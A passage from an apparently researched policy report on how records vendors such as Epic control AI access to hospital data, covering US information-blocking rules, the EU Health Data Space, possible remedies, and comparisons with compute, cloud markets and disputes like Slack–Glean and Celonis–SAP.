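The data-sharing rules also have a loophole for write-back, in which an outside company changes data in the record. Since early 2024, the infeasibility exception has let a vendor refuse such requests even when the change would be technically easy. The exception does not apply if the request comes from a hospital whose records the vendor handles, or from a company acting for that hospital. Epic could therefore refuse a sepsis start-up that approached it on its own, but should not be able to use the exception against one with a hospital contract.

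In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish this condition as part of HTI-5, which would also end the requirement for AI model cards. ONC was concerned that records vendors were exploiting their customers' confusion about the condition, and also their own right to check whether a request really came from the hospital, which a vendor could use to delay a rival for months. It made no finding against any particular vendor. It also argued that two-way connections had matured so much since 2023 that vendors no longer had good reason to dismiss such requests without looking into them. If the condition were removed, vendors could still refuse dangerous changes under the security and harm exceptions, or unduly burdensome ones under the rest of the infeasibility exception.

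ONC also proposed to narrow or remove another condition, which covers requests for unusual kinds of access. Suppose the start-up wants a live feed of urine output and the two sides can't agree on how to provide it. Epic can offer standard alternatives and then refuse the request, as long as it doesn't already give the same access to a substantial number of similar companies. This protects vendors from having to build custom access for everyone who asks. It also makes it easier to refuse access to new functions, because no similar company has them yet.

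ONC also proposed defining "access" and "use" to explicitly cover automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous artificial intelligence systems." Its examples included robotic process automation, in which software operates a program through its screens as a person would. Reed Smith read the change as confirming that the ban already covers APIs and AI agents, and ONC had taken much the same view in its guidance that month. The law firm McDermott concluded that the guidance and the proposals together would leave vendors fewer grounds to refuse requests.

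The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, includes none of these proposals. ONC amended the regulations on certification and the national exchange framework but left the information-blocking regulations unchanged. According to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), the agency has delayed its decision on information blocking, so the proposals could still return. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the whole rule as much less sweeping than the proposal. Pennic reports that ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, revised seven and kept 39.

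The records vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the delay and said that ONC had taken its concerns seriously. Its chair works for Altera Digital Health, which has under 3% of American hospitals, so the opposition didn't come only from Epic. Innovaccer, which sells health data software and would gain from easier access, gives a hostile account of the vendors' objections in *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*. It says they argued that the changes would add regulation, that the government hadn't properly counted the costs, and that developers needed to be able to limit which automated systems used their platforms. The last point has some merit, because an agent can send requests much faster than a person, and the vendor has to keep the record working for everybody else.

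### Certified interfaces, TEFCA and other federal programmes

The most concrete duty on vendors comes from certification. ONC's 2020 rule gave vendors until the end of 2022 to make certified systems support FHIR interfaces for reading the data on the federal list, one patient at a time or in bulk, and SMART, the standard for launching outside applications from the record. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's programmes, so a vendor that gave it up would soon lose customers.

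The 2020 rule also required vendors to offer these certified interfaces on terms no worse than those they gave themselves and their partners. This equal-treatment requirement covers only the certified interfaces, which are mostly for reading data. ONC now wants future interfaces to support automation better and to "move beyond read-only interactions", but it has left this to later rules and HTI-5 doesn't require it.

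The Cures Act also called for a national framework for exchanging records, which became the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). TEFCA connects the networks that carry records between institutions, so a hospital that joins one network can request a patient's records from members of the others. ASTP/ONC put TEFCA's rules into regulations in December 2024 and later withdrew the parts of the same package that it hadn't finalized. Participation is voluntary, and Epic takes part through its own network, Epic Nexus.

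TEFCA does little for the sepsis start-up, whose model reads the records of a hospital it already has a contract with. It could help slightly, for example by showing that the woman with the cough had been given an antibiotic at another hospital the week before. It doesn't let the start-up write to the hospital's records or display anything on the nurse's screen.

Other federal programmes mostly concern patients and insurers. In July 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, secured voluntary pledges from more than 60 companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to make records easier to exchange. The pledges also covered apps that use conversational AI to help patients. A 2024 CMS rule gave many insurers until January 2027 to offer their own FHIR interfaces. HHS's new privacy rule lets patients send their records to personal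 health apps for free, according to Pennic. A patient-facing AI company could use the privacy rule to get records without going through the hospital, but a tool for nurses couldn't, since it needs the data of every patient on the ward.

The table compares what an AI tool needs with what the two main sets of rules provide.

| Need | Certified interfaces | Information-blocking ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Required for the federal list | Covers nearly the whole record |
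| Bulk data | Required for the federal list | Covers identifiable records, but not Cosmos |
| Real-time feeds | Core reading requirement doesn't include them | May apply, but the vendor can offer another route |
| Write-back | Core requirement doesn't include it | Strong if the hospital asks, weak if the start-up asks alone |
| Placement on the screen | SMART launch required, but not a prominent position | May apply if poor placement stops staff from using the information |
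| Price | Limits on fees for certified interfaces | Fees must reflect costs, unless the two sides agree terms themselves |

Neither set of rules stops a vendor from announcing its own tool early or selling its AI tools as a cheap bundle. Those remain matters for competition law.

### Enforcement and results

In March 2026 Abulibdeh and colleagues called the $1 million fines "largely theoretical" because regulators hadn't publicised any enforcement actions that would deter vendors, although HHS had announced a crackdown in September 2025. Officials may have warned companies or settled complaints privately, but a fine that other vendors never hear about can't do much to deter them.

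So far the ban may have mattered most in a private lawsuit. PointClickCare, a large records vendor for nursing homes, used image puzzles to lock out the automated logins of Real Time Medical Systems, which analyses nursing-home records for signs that residents are getting worse. Real Time couldn't sue under the ban itself, so it sued under Maryland's unfair competition law and cited the ban to show that the conduct was wrongful. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order against the lockout. The court thought PointClickCare was probably blocking information and that its stated reasons probably didn't meet the ban's exceptions.

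This case is much closer to hospital AI than Particle's suit is, because Real Time had contracts with the nursing homes whose records it read. It also bears on whether Epic could use its terms to keep out agents that work through the screen. But the ruling was preliminary and rested on one state's law, and Real Time was defending access it already had.

There is some evidence that record exchange has improved. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer of these exchanges, which pass records between providers, say they encounter information blocking. ONC added that some companies could still be doing it often. The figures are self-reported and concern the movement of records between organisations. They don't show whether an AI developer can get write-back access.

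There is no comparable evidence that competition among records vendors has improved. Epic's share of hospital beds has risen considerably since 2018, two years before ONC issued the detailed rules. Epic might have grown faster without the rules, and hospitals that signed long contracts before 2020 couldn't respond to them quickly. Third-party AI is common in hospitals, but nobody seems to have tested whether the rules contributed to that.

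### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's rules are stricter. Its European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation, adopted in 2025, requires records systems to include a standard component for exchanging data and another for logging who has viewed the records. Abulibdeh and colleagues stress that before selling a system, a vendor must show in a test environment that the system can exchange data. American certification also involves testing, but American vendors may legally sell uncertified software.

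The regulation generally applies from March 2027. Its duties on records systems start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for laboratory results, medical images and discharge reports. A European sepsis start-up will therefore wait until 2031 for a guaranteed standard format for the blood tests its model uses. Even then, the regulation won't guarantee that the model can appear on the nurse's screen or order tests and treatments.

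The EHDS may do more for evaluation. It will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available through public bodies, which can let researchers and companies use it in secure environments for purposes that include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. A university could then compare several sepsis models on the same patients without a records vendor running the platform, which is hard to do with Cosmos.

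All of this is untested. Twenty-seven countries must make their health systems work with the same specifications, and there is no evidence yet on what compliance will cost. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that testing before sale could keep small vendors out of the market. It will be hard to judge whether the EHDS prevents a single vendor from dominating, because local and regional vendors already do well in much of Europe. Denmark and Finland may be the most useful places to watch, since both are EU countries with large Epic installations.

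### Equal access for outside tools

Adler-Milstein, Murray and Wachter focus on making third-party tools easier to integrate, which Wachter considers the most important kind of change. He also lists testing third-party tools among the problems to fix. The strongest version of easier integration would be an equal-access rule requiring a vendor to offer outside developers the same functions, on the same terms, as its own AI teams.

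The 2020 rule on certified interfaces is a useful model, but extending it to everything a built-in tool does would be difficult. Epic's scribe doesn't need a public interface to put a note in the chart, because Epic writes both programs. Epic would have to build, document and maintain interfaces that it doesn't need itself, and it might delay new features until those interfaces were ready. Regulators would also face the problem, raised by the Supreme Court in *Trinko*, of deciding whether the outside interface was as good as Epic's own access.

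A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. A vendor that gave any outside partner a function, such as write-back for notes, would have to offer it to that partner's competitors too. Regulators would only need to compare contracts and documentation. The rule would help scribe companies that compete with Epic's partners, but it wouldn't cover functions that Epic keeps entirely for itself, and it might make Epic less willing to have partners.

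Better test environments would probably be the cheapest improvement. Epic could supply a practice system with thousands of invented patients, some of whom develop sepsis over several days, and let start-ups test alerts and write-back there. That would reveal technical faults before a hospital spent staff time on them. Checking whether the predictions were accurate would still require real patients.

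ONC could also finish the work it put off in October. Abolishing the write-back condition would cost the government little, although vendors would have more requests to assess. One commenter on an earlier ONC proposal suggested independent appeals against claims of infeasibility and public reports of every claim. Publishing the claims seems worthwhile even without the appeals, because it would show how often vendors refuse, whom they refuse and why. That evidence now comes out mainly through lawsuits.

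Equal access would make outside tools easier to deploy, but a hospital might still prefer Epic's because of their price or because it already trusts the company.

### Mandatory exchange and public infrastructure

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring any vendor above a certain market share to join TEFCA. Epic has already joined, so the requirement would change little unless it also raised the standard of exchange. They complain that participants need only provide basic exchange, while data move best inside Epic's own network, Care Everywhere. A tougher mandate could require vendors to exchange records with other systems as effectively as they do within their own.

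This would affect AI mainly by reducing the advantage Epic gets from having so many neighbouring hospitals as customers. A hospital might then be more willing to choose a different system, or to threaten to. But the change would take years to affect the market, and the cost of migrating would remain.

They also suggest that the government build a shared exchange network, much as it has paid for other infrastructure. This would need a lot of capital and permanent maintenance, and organisations that have often disagreed about standards would have to agree on them. The idea dates back to at least 2015. A reader's comment on Wachter's essay quotes an interview from his book of that year with David Brailer, a former head of ONC. Brailer said he would have spent the federal subsidies for records systems on standards, training and a cloud-based "medical Internet" rather than giving them directly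 to providers.

### Separation, utility regulation and open source

Structural separation would stop a vendor from owning both the core records system and services built on top of it. Abulibdeh and colleagues have hosting, analytics and billing in mind, but the same logic applies to AI, where separation would directly address a vendor's motive for obstructing other companies' AI.

Separating AI tools from the health record would require deciding where the record ends, which is difficult. A warning about a drug allergy is surely part of the record, and a chatbot that answers billing questions probably isn't, but a tool that summarises a patient's chart could be classed as either. The split would achieve little if the separated AI company kept most of its hospital customers. Hospitals would also have to pay for splitting systems that now work together. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that separations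 in other industries have taken years, and they suggest starting with pilot programmes or applying the rule only above a certain market share.

Under utility-style regulation, the vendor would stay whole, but a public board could set its prices and require it to serve everyone on fair terms. This could work tolerably for a stable service, such as reading laboratory results through an API. It would work badly for new AI functions, because the board would have to price functions that didn't exist when it last set prices. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that government may lack the necessary expertise and that a dominant vendor might end up shaping the rules. A guaranteed return could also make the vendor less eager to improve its software.

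Open-source components could make hospitals less dependent on one supplier by letting them run a free scheduling or note-writing module beside their main system. Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that comparable components would cost the government hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, plus maintenance. VistA, the Veterans Health Administration's own system, was widely admired, but the Department of Veterans Affairs still decided to replace it with Cerner's. Modules would also have to connect to the main record, so hospitals would still need good interfaces from the vendor.

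Abulibdeh and colleagues also suggest requiring vendors to publish their proprietary data models, which describe how a system organises its data. This would cost much less and would help a start-up find the fields it needs, but it wouldn't solve the problem of hospitals that use the same flowsheet row for different measurements.

### Purchasing terms set by hospitals

Without waiting for these remedies, a hospital could require in its contract that the vendor give a year's notice before withdrawing any interface that a third-party tool uses, or that outside tools get write-back access within a fixed number of days. It could also ask for a copy of the activity logs in a form that it can check independently. Nonalgorithmic similarly recommends that hospitals require AI documentation in the purchase agreement and again at each model update.

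Contract terms are cheap and can be as specific as a hospital likes. But most hospitals have already signed contracts, and small ones that join a larger neighbour's Epic system rely on terms the neighbour negotiated. Hospitals could agree on a set of standard terms and ask for them together, although their lawyers would want to check that this didn't break competition law.

A bigger obstacle may be that many hospitals don't want to push their vendors. A hospital that is happy with its vendor's AI may not bargain to protect start-ups whose products it doesn't plan to use.

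### Privacy and large technology firms

All the remedies that widen access put patients' privacy at risk. Each new connection gives another company patient data, which could be exposed in a breach. HIPAA covers companies that handle records for a hospital, but generally not apps that patients choose. Companies can also misuse the exchange networks, as the GuardDog case showed.

Network requests from strangers pose a greater privacy risk than a tool under contract, which the hospital can disconnect. A rule could therefore require strict identity checks for requests between institutions while still requiring vendors to let a hospital's chosen tools write to its records system. Vendors and hospitals could reduce the danger of wrong orders by testing each tool and limiting what it may change.

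Wider access could also help large technology firms more than start-ups. Amazon and OpenAI already have links to Epic and can afford lawyers, security audits and low prices that a small company can't. If Epic had to let any outside agent read and write everything, doctors might end up working mainly through an assistant from one of these firms. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that reform could shift market power without spreading it.

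This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Full write-back for general-purpose agents would be worth most to the firms with the best general models. Cheap test environments and published data models would help small developers more, because large firms can already pay engineers to work around the lack of them. Even so, a hospital that could choose between assistants from Epic, Amazon and OpenAI would be better off than one that could use only Epic's, provided it could switch between them.

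## How does control of records compare with control of cloud services and computing power?

Amazon and OpenAI, which could gain a lot from wider access to hospital records, also feature in an older argument about who controls AI. It concerns compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the cloud companies that rent it out. The tests people apply to compute and cloud services can also be applied to records, which pass some of them.

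### The argument about compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can steer AI better through compute than through data or algorithms. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Chips and the calculations they perform are also easy to count, and very few firms can make the chips.

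They rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate data low on detectability and concentration and medium on the other two. These ratings are their own judgements, but the reasoning is sound. Anyone who has a dataset can copy it almost for free, and many people can use it at once, whereas two developers can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

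A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, to direct compute towards some projects, and to stop dangerous ones. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

Most predictive AI in hospitals needs little computing power. A sepsis model is tiny beside a large language model and can run on ordinary servers, so controls aimed at the largest models wouldn't affect it. Sastry and colleagues also accept that restricting compute is a weak way to control deployment, because somebody can run a copy of a finished model on modest hardware that no regulator will find.

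### Who controls the chips

Control is tightest at the start of the chip supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data centre graphics chips at more than 90%, based on sources from 2021 and 2023.

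Chip design is now less concentrated than Nvidia's figure suggests. The research group Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designs itself. Designing its own chips reduces Google's dependence on Nvidia but not on manufacturers like TSMC.

The data centres have more owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter puts the share at about two thirds, and its writer suspects this is the peak. The estimates don't cover every chip and are almost a year old.

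Ownership of AI compute is probably less concentrated than the American hospital records market, which scores about 2,700 on the HHI. If five owners split 71% of the world's AI compute equally, they would contribute about 1,000 points. For those five to reach 2,700, one would need about 51% of the world's AI compute while the other four had 5% each. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account of Nvidia's sales, in which the top four or five customers made up about half of data-centre revenue.

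These owners matter because AI developers rent from them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five companies for compute. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A start-up with a sepsis model or a scribe needs little compute and can therefore rent it from many places.

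### The argument about cloud services

Cloud providers sell processing, storage and software over the internet. Critics worry that there are few large ones, that customers struggle to leave, and that the largest have invested in the AI developers that rent from them.

Some of the best evidence on market shares and switching comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) puts Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) at 30% to 40% each of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google at 5% to 10%. Those ranges imply an HHI between 1,800 and 3,400, which makes this market about as concentrated as the hospital records market.

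Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, according to the CMA. Hospitals have changed records vendor more often, at about 8% a year between 2005 and 2019, although the rate has since fallen. The comparison is rough, because the CMA's figure includes many small firms and because cloud customers can add a second provider without leaving the first. Large customers often do so, though they usually keep most of their spending with one provider. A hospital can't sensibly split its patients' charts between two vendors, such as Epic and MEDITECH.

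Cloud customers stay with a provider partly because it charges egress fees for moving data out. Providers also build their services differently, so customers who switch have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well, and that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

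The CMA also found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers. AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, though the CMA expected that role to grow. It considered Microsoft, AWS and Google strong in AI computing and AI services, partly because of their partnerships with model developers, and other cloud providers much weaker. Businesses have adopted a lot more AI since the decision in July 2025.

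The CMA's evidence on Microsoft's licensing is more relevant to Epic. AWS and Google need to buy Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, because their customers want to run it. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged these rivals more for the software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. AWS and Google passed on at least part of the cost, and the CMA judged that Microsoft's practices weakened them as competitors.

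A regulator could apply the same price test to a records vendor. Suppose a hospital uses a start-up's sepsis tool that makes 10.5 million calls a year to Epic's private interfaces. At one cent each, the calls alone would cost the start-up $105,000 a year. If Epic sold the hospital a bundle that included its own sepsis model for $100,000, the start-up would lose money at any price that matched the bundle. That would be good evidence of leverage, much better than market shares. Nobody seems to have published the prices needed to run this test on Epic.

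### What regulators have done about cloud services

The CMA's 2025 decision recommended investigating whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label that lets the regulator write rules for a particular company. In March 2026, the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes from the two companies instead. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) emphasises that these commitments are not binding.

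By October, both companies had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that the CMA still wants the companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between them. The regulator will report again in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation. Voluntary commitments have produced some quick results on fees, which are easy to change and check, but have done less about the technical barriers.

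In May 2026 the CMA also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, which is a closer parallel to hospital records than cloud infrastructure is. Offices work in Windows and Office every day, much as hospitals work in the EHR, and Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, inside that software. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) argues that competitors, including start-ups, must be able to integrate easily with established products that businesses rely on. Wachter and his co-authors want much the same for hospitals.

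In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disputes the proposal and says its products are open and interoperable. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. If the CMA then writes rules on access for rival AI tools, it will have to define equal access in enough detail to enforce it, and American regulators could learn from the attempt.

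The European Union has gone further. Its Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025 and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. According to DLA Piper (2025), the right overrides minimum terms in older contracts, but providers can still charge early termination penalties they disclosed beforehand. The ban won't cover data transfer fees for customers who use several clouds at the same time, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

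The Data Act covers software that a provider hosts, so it may well apply to a records system that a vendor hosts for a European hospital. But it wouldn't help the hospital much, because it doesn't require the old provider to rebuild the service at the new one (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and rebuilding is most of the work when a hospital changes its EHR. Even a $1 million charge for exporting data would have added less than 0.1% to the $1.2 billion that Partners HealthCare spent on moving to Epic.

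### Cloud companies' investments in AI developers

The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. According to the FTC, these involved more than $20 billion of investment. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' equity and revenue, along with certain rights to be consulted, exercise control and demand exclusivity. All three cloud companies also make their own AI models.

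The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) says the partnerships could affect other companies' access to compute and engineers. It doesn't assess whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners supported its release only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

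Epic's relationship with Abridge, a scribe company it invested in and now competes with, is a small version of the same arrangement. Abridge could sell to hospitals that use other records systems, just as an AI developer can rent from another cloud company. The investor's influence depends on how easily the developer could do so and whether its contract allows it.

### The same tests applied to records

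| Test | Compute | Cloud services | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | One maker of the most advanced lithography machines; five owners of about 70% of AI compute | AWS and Microsoft, with 30% to 40% each in the UK and European Economic Area | Epic, with 43.7% of US acute care hospitals; mostly local vendors abroad |
| Substitutability | Very low for advanced manufacturing, higher for rented chips | Fair for new customers, low for established ones | Fair for a hospital choosing its first system, very low afterwards |
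| Ability to exclude | High, because chips are physical objects | High for one provider, but customers can try another | High for live data, write-back and screen space, low for copied data; US law limits refusals |
| Reach | Every sector that uses large models | Almost every sector | Health care, and only the vendor's own customers |
| Stage of AI affected | Mainly training, and use on a large scale | Training and use | Mainly local testing and use; training on pooled patient records |
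| Who can regulate | Governments with authority over a few chip companies | Competition authorities, and the EU through the Data Act | Federal health agencies, the FTC and states; hospitals through contracts |

The low rating that Sastry and colleagues give data applies to only part of what a records vendor controls. A hospital can extract ten years of records and give a university a copy to train a model on, and the vendor can't take the copy back. But a sepsis model in use needs the live feed, because a copy made at midnight won't show that a patient's blood pressure fell at three in the morning. Its warning also needs a place on the nurse's screen, and nobody can copy that or the feed. Control of records therefore resembles control of data, which is easy to copy, when a model is being trained, but is closer to control of chips when the model is used at the bedside.

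The pooled records in Epic's Cosmos database are a partial exception. A rival could in principle assemble something similar by asking hundreds of hospitals for copies. Copying the records would be easy once a hospital gave permission, but the rival would need a separate agreement with each hospital, and the data would arrive in different forms.

A records vendor's power is also much narrower. If Epic denied a company access to all its interfaces, the company could still train any model it liked and sell it to banks and schools, and to hospitals that use Oracle Health or MEDITECH. A developer that couldn't get advanced chips would struggle to build a leading model for anyone.

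Control of records gives more power than control of cloud services over a start-up that sells only to American hospitals. If AWS closed its account, the start-up would have some bad weeks and then move to Microsoft or Google. If Epic closed its connections, the start-up could lose hospitals with 56.9% of the country's acute care beds, and no other supplier could restore its access. Control of records may therefore give a lot of power over AI in hospitals, though it gives very little over AI in general.

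Records vendors are also well placed to see how hospitals use AI, the area where Sastry and colleagues find compute least useful. A chip maker does not know when a ward starts using a new sepsis tool. Epic usually does, because outside tools have to register with it before they can connect. It would miss a scribe that runs on a doctor's phone, or an agent that logs in as a person would.

The federal government has already used records vendors in roughly the way that Sastry and colleagues suggest using compute. It applied the model-card rule to predictive AI through certified records software, because regulating a few dozen vendors is easier than regulating thousands of hospitals. That rule ends within weeks, but a future government could take the same approach. It would then be using Epic's position for public purposes, which would give it some reason to want Epic to keep that position.

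### Who depends on whom

Records vendors also buy AI from the companies that dominate compute and cloud services. Microsoft (2023) announced an expanded partnership with Epic and described dozens of planned tools, with new features built on its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a pipeline that feeds language models "like GPT-4" into the record. A hospital that uses one of these features to draft a discharge summary therefore relies on Epic, Microsoft's data centres, OpenAI's model and the chipmaker.

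This gives Microsoft some power over Epic, and how much depends on what each would lose if the other ended the relationship. Without Microsoft, Epic could switch to another language model, since several companies sell good ones, but it would have to retest each feature, and hospitals might have worse drafts or none for a while. The sepsis model, the medication checks and the record itself don't need a language model and would keep working.

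Without Epic, Microsoft would lose the connection that puts its scribe's notes into the chart at Epic hospitals. That would badly damage its medical scribe business but barely affect the rest of the company. The hospital is in the weakest position, since it can't replace either Epic or the model behind Epic's features on its own.

Epic's own AI scribe records the conversation through Epic's mobile apps and uses Microsoft's speech technology to turn it into text, according to Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025). If Microsoft raised its price sharply, Epic could look elsewhere. Fierce Healthcare lists half a dozen other companies with scribes in growing use, including Ambience, Suki and Nabla. A hospital that wanted to replace Epic would have far fewer alternatives.

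Epic also relies on Anthropic, though less visibly to hospitals. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain discusses Epic's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, more than half of which comes from people who aren't developers. Anthropic published the interview as marketing, so it had no reason to include complaints. Epic also used an Anthropic model to find the security flaws it disclosed in September 2026. Losing either tool would slow Epic's engineers down but wouldn't shut down any hospital systems.

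Model makers are becoming competitors of records vendors as well as their suppliers. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released products for health care organisations and consumers, and Anthropic's included infrastructure for handling protected patient data. Either company could sell to hospitals without going through the records vendor. But their assistants would still need access to patient charts, and OpenAI's link to Epic is read-only. Epic decides what OpenAI's model can do in the record, even though Epic could not build as good a model itself.

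Epic has started building its own models. Its Curiosity family is trained on anonymised patient records, and researchers gained access to it in a virtual laboratory in February 2026, according to TechTarget. Hain says medical event models of this kind improve predictably with scale, as language models do. If so, Epic will need much more compute to keep improving them. Training its own models would make Epic less dependent on OpenAI and more dependent on whoever owns the data centres. Epic will probably also keep buying language models, because models that predict a patient's next diagnosis don't obviously replace a language model that writes clear letters.

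Oracle is the only one of the five big compute owners that is also a major hospital records vendor. It could run its records software and its AI in its own data centres while renting capacity to AI developers. Yet Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, nearly all of them to a company that owns far less compute. This suggests that control of compute does not carry over easily into control of records. Hospitals seem to choose a records system for reasons that have little to do with how much compute the vendor owns.

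Oracle's records and cloud businesses may compete for money. According to an undated HIT Consultant headline, Oracle may sell Cerner, its records business, to fund a $156 billion deal with OpenAI, though this is speculation. A sale would put the records business under an owner its customers hadn't chosen. It would also separate the one large American records vendor with its own AI data centres from those data centres.

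## Does the same pattern appear outside health care?

Companies, banks and governments also rely on outside suppliers to store or link their records, and some of those suppliers have restricted access or begun charging for it. The resulting disputes help show whether control of records affects which AI an institution uses. Slack's dispute is the most similar to Epic's, because Slack's owner also sells AI and changed the terms on which rivals could read customers' messages.

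### Slack and Salesforce

Salesforce, a business software company, owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Messages often explain decisions that no other document covers, which makes them useful to AI assistants that answer employees' questions. Glean, which sells one of these assistants, used to copy a customer's Slack messages into a searchable index that also covered the customer's other software. If an employee asked why the company had dropped a supplier, Glean could match a Slack conversation with a contract stored elsewhere.

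Slack's new API terms took effect on 29 May 2025 for new applications and on 30 June for existing ones. They ban bulk exports of messages and lasting copies or indexes of them, according to The National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Slack also limited new installations of commercial applications sold outside its Marketplace. Under its *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), they get one request a minute, returning at most 15 messages, for each of the two functions that read conversations. Software that a customer builds for itself gets at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages each. At those rates, reading a million messages would take an unlisted commercial application about 46 days and an in-house one 20 minutes.

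Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presented the changes as protection for customers' data. This argument is reasonable, because if a company removes an employee from a private channel, an outside index that hasn't caught up might still show that employee the channel's messages. Glean warned its customers that the changes would make it harder to use their own data with the AI product they had picked, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2025). Slack's worry about unvetted software can't be the whole explanation, because the ban on lasting copies also affected Glean, which is an official Marketplace application. Salesforce also had a commercial motive, since it has its own AI products, Slackbot and Agentforce.

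Slack offers a Real-time Search API in place of bulk copying. It finds messages at the moment someone asks a question and doesn't let the developer store them. Slack (2026) announced the API's release in February 2026, along with an MCP server for outside AI agents. The Letter Two (2026) reported that by then more than 50 partners had built on the two tools and agents' use of them had grown 25-fold in four months.

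Glean switched to live search on 3 March 2026. Its software now searches Slack for relevant messages and holds them in memory while it writes an answer, without adding them to an index. According to Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, Glean can't override the results Slack returns, its daily digest no longer works, and each employee has to authorise the application before it can access their private channels. Glean also says customers need a documented exception from Slack to keep long-term indexing.

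This is leverage in the sense used for Epic, because Slack made a rival's product worse by withdrawing something the rival needed. It is much weaker evidence that Slack changed which AI its customers chose. Glean still works in Slack, and nobody seems to have published how many customers left it for Salesforce's tools. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate that works inside Slack channels. *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Salesforce promoted Claude Tag publicly, although some employees worried that it competed with Slackbot and Agentforce. A company trying to keep all rival AI out would be unlikely to do that. Salesforce may be content to host other companies' AI as long as the messages stay in Slack.

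Hospitals have more protection than Slack's customers. Epic promises 90 days' notice of important changes in its published API agreement, whereas Slack applied its new terms to new applications on the day it announced them. The federal ban on information blocking covers health records but not office messages.

Owners of business records outside health care have also tightened access. Salesforce imposed stricter partner terms on companies that move data out of its customer-records software, and Fivetran, one of those companies, refused them. Fivetran's chief executive said the change was commercially motivated, while Salesforce told the publication Salesforce Ben that it was responding to attacks through connected software. In November 2026, Google introduced new controls on AI assistants' access to Gmail, and business customers and developers complained that these could make agents harder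 to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

### Celonis and SAP

SAP, a German company, sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, in which large companies keep their accounts, orders and stock records. Celonis, also German, sells process-mining software, which analyses those records to find where a company's processes are slow or break down. SAP sells process-mining software too.

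Celonis sued SAP in a San Francisco federal court in March 2025, and its complaint closely matches the distinction between owning health records and controlling access to them. Celonis says that customers own their data under SAP's own terms and often keep them on their own servers. But it alleges that SAP gradually narrowed the ways customers could extract their data through a series of technical notes. According to Mondaq, Celonis says in its proposed second amended complaint that SAP now permits extraction only through OData, a web interface that SAP no longer supports for this purpose, and Datasphere, an SAP product that Celonis considers far too expensive for extraction.

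In June 2025 the two companies agreed to a truce. SAP promised not to interfere with Celonis's extraction tool or charge customers extra for using it until the case ends, and Celonis withdrew its request for a court order (Celonis (2025)). Celonis's customers therefore didn't have to change tools, at least during the truce. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuit that led to the truce.

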